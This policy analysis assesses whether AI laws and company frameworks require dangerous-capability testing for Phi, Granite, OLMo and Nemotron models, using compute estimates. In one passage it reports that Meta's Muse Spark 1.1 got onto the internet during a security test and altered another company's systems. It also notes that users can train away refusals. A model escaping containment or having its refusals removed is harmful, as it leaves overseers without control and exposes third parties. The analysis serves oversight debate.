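Neither the main AI laws nor the developers' own commitments seem to require a test for dangerous abilities, with or without refusals, on any Phi, Granite or OLMo model. The laws' strictest duties apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and Microsoft now uses the same laws to decide which of its models need further review. Nemotron models come closest to the thresholds. By a rough estimate, Nemotron-4 340B exceeds the EU's threshold for the strictest duties, while the newer Nemotron 3 Ultra reaches about two-thirds of it.

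### Who signed what

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the 16 organisations that made these voluntary commitments in May 2024, including Microsoft and IBM. NVIDIA was not among them but appears to have joined later. The UK government's page of the same name (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists NVIDIA's framework with those of other signatories.

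| | Seoul commitments | Framework for severe risks | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed in May 2024 | Published | Signed |
| NVIDIA | Apparently joined later | Published | Not listed |
| IBM | Signed in May 2024 | Summary of existing practices only | Signed |
| Ai2 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promise to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to release a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can release a less capable model with little or no testing without breaking its promise.

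The EU code is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

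The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Microsoft's and IBM's signatures therefore don't commit them to safety tests on Phi or Granite. NVIDIA, whose models are closest to the systemic-risk threshold, is not on the list of signatories.

### What triggers a legal duty

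The laws mostly rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

| Law | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Guideline of more than 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Safety evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025 |
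| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports, safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

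The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for California and New York and the dates of all three state laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois audits the first that any US state has required.

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties. A developer must normally document how it trained and tested a general-purpose model, including evaluation results, and give this documentation to regulators on request. It must also give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

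The exemption makes sense for architecture, which anyone can inspect in an open-weight model, but less sense for safety tests, because the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. A company could legally withhold an unfavourable result for a small open model, as long as no other duty applied.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. California's law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. An open-weight model above the US threshold would therefore face the same basic duties as a hosted one.

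### Estimating training compute

A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some parts of the network, so only the active parameters count.

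| Model | Parameters used | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3.2B active | 25 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 8B | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 12B active (assumed) | 26 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
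| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B active | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340B | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% |

Most figures come from the developers' own reports. The token count for Nano comes from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). In the row for Super VL, we assume that it has as many active parameters as Nemotron 3 Super, which has 12 billion according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026).

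The newest small models are unlikely to have reached the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Even if all 30 billion parameters of the largest Granite 4.2 model were active, IBM would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than twice what NVIDIA used for Super VL. Microsoft would have needed about 725 trillion for Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters.

Ultra is the uncertain case because the estimate covers only pretraining, while the Act counts all computing intended to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised models to act as teachers for Ultra, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. If post-training and this other work used about half as much computing as pretraining, the total would pass 10²⁵.

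Synthetic data alone would not be enough. For example, NVIDIA used Microsoft's Phi-4 to produce about 428 billion tokens of code data for Ultra. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this used about

2 × 14 billion × 428 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations,

or 0.1% of the threshold. NVIDIA could resolve the uncertainty by publishing one figure for the whole of Ultra's training.

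### Which duties follow

Phi-3-mini falls below even the EU's guideline threshold for general-purpose models. Phi-4, Granite 3.0 8B, Olmo 3 32B and Nemotron 3 Nano exceed it, so their developers have the basic duties, though the open-source exemption reduces these where the licence qualifies. For models released since 2 August 2025, such as Olmo 3, the duties applied at release. Developers of older models, such as Phi-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

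Nemotron-4 340B also dates from before August 2025. If it remains on the EU market, NVIDIA will have until August 2027 to meet the systemic-risk duties, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. NVIDIA could try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and it would have a good case because much better open models now exist. Ultra came out in June 2026, so if its total compute exceeds 10²⁵, the duties already apply.

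None of these models reaches 10²⁶ training operations. Nemotron-4 340B would have needed more than five times as much computing as it used to fall under California's law, and Ultra about 15 times as much. Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM easily exceed the law's $500 million revenue threshold, but the law still doesn't cover their smaller models. If Microsoft trains a hosted model above the computing threshold, it will have to report on that model but not on Phi.

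NVIDIA could fairly soon have a model subject to the EU's strictest duties. It hasn't given a size or token count for Nemotron 4 Super, but a successor to Ultra with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is enough to trigger those duties but well below the US threshold.

### Microsoft's framework leaves Phi to its general programme

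Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities in its most advanced models:

1. Microsoft decides whether the framework covers a model. It covers any model subject to frontier rules under laws such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also covers models that Microsoft has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing used for the original.
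2. Staff test a covered model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. They do so during and after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months.
3. If the results suggest frontier abilities, staff test for specific dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. They use fine-tuning and tools to bring out the most the model can do.
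4. Staff rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft promises to add safeguards to a model rated high or critical until it is medium or below, and to pause development and deployment if it can't.

The third step resembles the hostile retraining that OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and it would answer many objections to Microsoft's tests of Phi. But the framework doesn't mention Phi, and Phi-3-mini and Phi-4 are far outside its scope according to the compute estimates. They fall under Microsoft's general AI programme. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says this programme gives models "relevant evaluation". Outsiders can't tell from that phrase whether a Phi model has to pass any particular test.

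Microsoft's fine-tuning rule is also unlikely to cover Phi. Fine-tuning Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 16 billion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.16% of the computing used for Phi-4. This is about 1/200 of the amount that the rule counts as substantial, although reasoning training of this kind can greatly improve a model's results in mathematics and science.

Microsoft presents the framework as proportional because it doesn't burden less capable models. Its second step is a good example of starting with an inexpensive test, but Phi doesn't get this test because Microsoft uses the law to exclude small models before measuring what they can do. According to the change log, Microsoft aligned the framework's scope with regulation in February 2026, so its commitment adds little protection where the law sets no duty. Running the second step once on each new Phi model would be an inexpensive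 way to check whether the exclusion is justified.

Some later steps would also need adapting for open weights. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model can receive the lowest rating because it "does not respond" to dangerous requests, but a user can remove those refusals with further training. Two other safeguards in the framework, monitoring for abuse and releasing a model to trusted users first, no longer help once Microsoft publishes the weights.

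### NVIDIA's framework and the word "frontier"

NVIDIA sorts models by their intended use, capabilities and autonomy (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, 2025). It scores each model from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the highest score determines the category. A translation model for shops might score 1. An autonomous agent with human oversight scores 4, as does a model with a wide variety of distinct abilities. A model with a wide but undefined range of abilities scores 5, and NVIDIA would give any frontier model this score.

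At level 4, the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment. At level 5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve it. NVIDIA's model card for Ultra (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model for complex agentic work, so it should reach at least level 4. The same probably applies to the larger Nemotron 3.5 models. As written, NVIDIA's framework therefore covers smaller models than Microsoft's, because a model doesn't need to exceed a compute threshold to get a detailed assessment.

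But a detailed assessment isn't necessarily a demanding one. Simkin and colleagues calculate the risk from each hazard as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability),

with a maximum of 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Hazards that are harder to detect or predict get higher values. The formula measures severity only by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins. It has no term for the number of victims, so a fault that permanently and instantly harms one person gets the same severity score as an attack that kills thousands.

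The framework's worked example also fits hosted models better than downloadable ones. In the example, the disinformation risk score falls from 49 to 5 after NVIDIA blocks harmful prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark. (The numbers must be illustrative, since no combination of the permitted values gives 49.) Someone who runs Nemotron on their own computer can leave out the first two protections, so the score for a downloaded copy could stay much closer to 49. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model.

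Simkin and colleagues say frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA" in the version of their document that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a revision. Since then, it has released Ultra, which its model card describes as "frontier-scale". It has also formed the Nemotron Coalition, which The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA forms Nemotron Coalition to promote open frontier AI research* describes as an effort to advance open frontier models. NVIDIA says Nemotron 4 Super will use data and expertise from the coalition.

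The statement may still be true under NVIDIA's definition, which requires a frontier model to exceed the abilities of the most advanced models in existence. Ultra doesn't exceed them, since Kimi K2.6 beat it by 67.2 to 56.4 on a test of computer terminal tasks in NVIDIA's own comparison. But the definition is too narrow to be much use, because it excludes a model that equals the best one, while the Seoul definition includes such a model. NVIDIA's *What Are Frontier Models?* uses a third definition, the most advanced models available at a given moment, and treats Nemotron as separate from them.

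The category determines whether an independent committee has to approve the release, and it also affects testing. NVIDIA says it will stress-test frontier models for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The benchmark table in Ultra's model card covers subjects such as coding, reasoning and long documents, but none of these four dangers. NVIDIA should revise the framework before it releases the Nemotron 4 models, and state each model's level.

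### IBM has no separate category for dangerous models

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) presents the company's existing governance as its response to the Seoul commitments. It describes four stages for Granite: data preparation, training, evaluation and vulnerability screening, and improvement after feedback. It sets no capability or compute threshold at which a Granite model would get a deeper assessment. METR therefore says IBM has not published a framework for severe risks.

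IBM's limit of 0.8 on AttaQ is more concrete than anything Microsoft has published for Phi, but it mainly concerns offensive and harmful chat. Granite is probably too far from the frontier to need a framework for catastrophic risks today, but a framework would also help IBM recognize when that changes. IBM could start from METR's draft example for "pre-frontier" AI, as could Ai2, which has made no commitment comparable to IBM's.

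### The US voluntary review

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models. This is uncertain because the administration was still refusing to release information about the review in early November, as The Information reported.

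MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far, because opposing a ban doesn't imply that open models should be exempt from safety review.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because an outside tester had misconfigured the test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and it won't be able to withdraw them once it does. It would be odd for the government to review version 1.1, which Meta can still withdraw, but not version 1.2.

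Opponents say that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning. This is only a partial answer, because the provider of a closed model can close the customer's account or refuse to fine-tune the model. A better answer is that reviewers could test the model without its safeguards before release.

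The other main objection is that a ban on a model that fails its review could not be enforced. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get models through Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which US law can reach. He expects a ban to cut ordinary use a good deal, and it probably would, but a determined attacker needs only one copy. The objection is weaker if the review happens before publication, when there are no copies to recall.

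Including open-weight models in the review would probably make little difference to Phi, Granite or OLMo, since the review is for highly capable models. It might cover the largest Nemotron models, which gives NVIDIA a direct interest in keeping open weights excluded, as well as its interest in selling chips. NVIDIA may still be right that open models help smaller businesses compete, but that is a reason to keep any review quick and cheap rather than to have none.

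### Whether compute is a fair proxy

Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training, regulators can check it against electricity and chip use, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. It also tracks ability reasonably well among models built the same way at the same time. In FAR.AI's tests of Llama 3, for instance, the largest model scored much higher on knowledge of dangerous biology than the smallest.

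The relationship between training compute and capability does not hold across model generations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 25 times as many as Phi-4, yet Phi-4 easily beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the GPQA science questions. Some of that may reflect training aimed at benchmarks. But NVIDIA reports 87.0% for Ultra, which used about a third of GPT-4's compute, compared with 31.0% for GPT-4. That gap is too large to dismiss. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold.

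Better data explains part of the improvement. In an experiment described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, researchers continued training a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, with and without new synthetic questions and answers. The new data raised its GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. The compute formula would give both versions the same figure because the amount of training was the same. The questions imitated the training sections of public benchmarks, so the model may partly have learned the style of the test. But a compute threshold would also fail to detect a similar gain in dangerous knowledge.

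Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can also let a small developer remain far below the threshold while benefiting from a model that another company used far more computing to train. NVIDIA's post-training data for Ultra includes material from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The EU's method can count the computing used to produce those answers, but Ultra's total doesn't include the much larger amount used to train the stronger models.

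Mixture-of-experts models expose another weakness of compute thresholds. Ultra stores what it has learned in 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. If regulators counted all 550 billion, the estimate of training compute would be 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. The active count is the right one for measuring computation, but it isn't clear that it also reflects how much knowledge a model stores.

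Compute is also unrelated to how many people use a model, and the number of users matters for harms such as bad medical advice. Aion Instruct could reach far more people through Edge than Nemotron 3 Ultra, which needs a server with at least eight high-end chips.

Simkin and colleagues argue that intended use, abilities and autonomy are a better guide to risk than compute. Abilities and autonomy do measure risk more directly, but a developer can describe its model's intended use cautiously, and people who download the weights can ignore that description. Developers who classify their own models may also be too optimistic about the risk. A compute threshold is a cruder measure, but it gives developers less room to argue for a lower classification.

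The EU Act partly addresses these problems because the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users. But the Commission has to learn about a capable small model before it can act, and the open-source exemption removes the duty to document the evaluations that would reveal one. A modest change would keep the exemption for most paperwork but require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²³ operations to publish the result of one inexpensive test of dangerous knowledge. Ai2 already publishes WMDP scores for its post-trained Olmo 3 models, so a non-profit has shown it can do most of what this rule would require.
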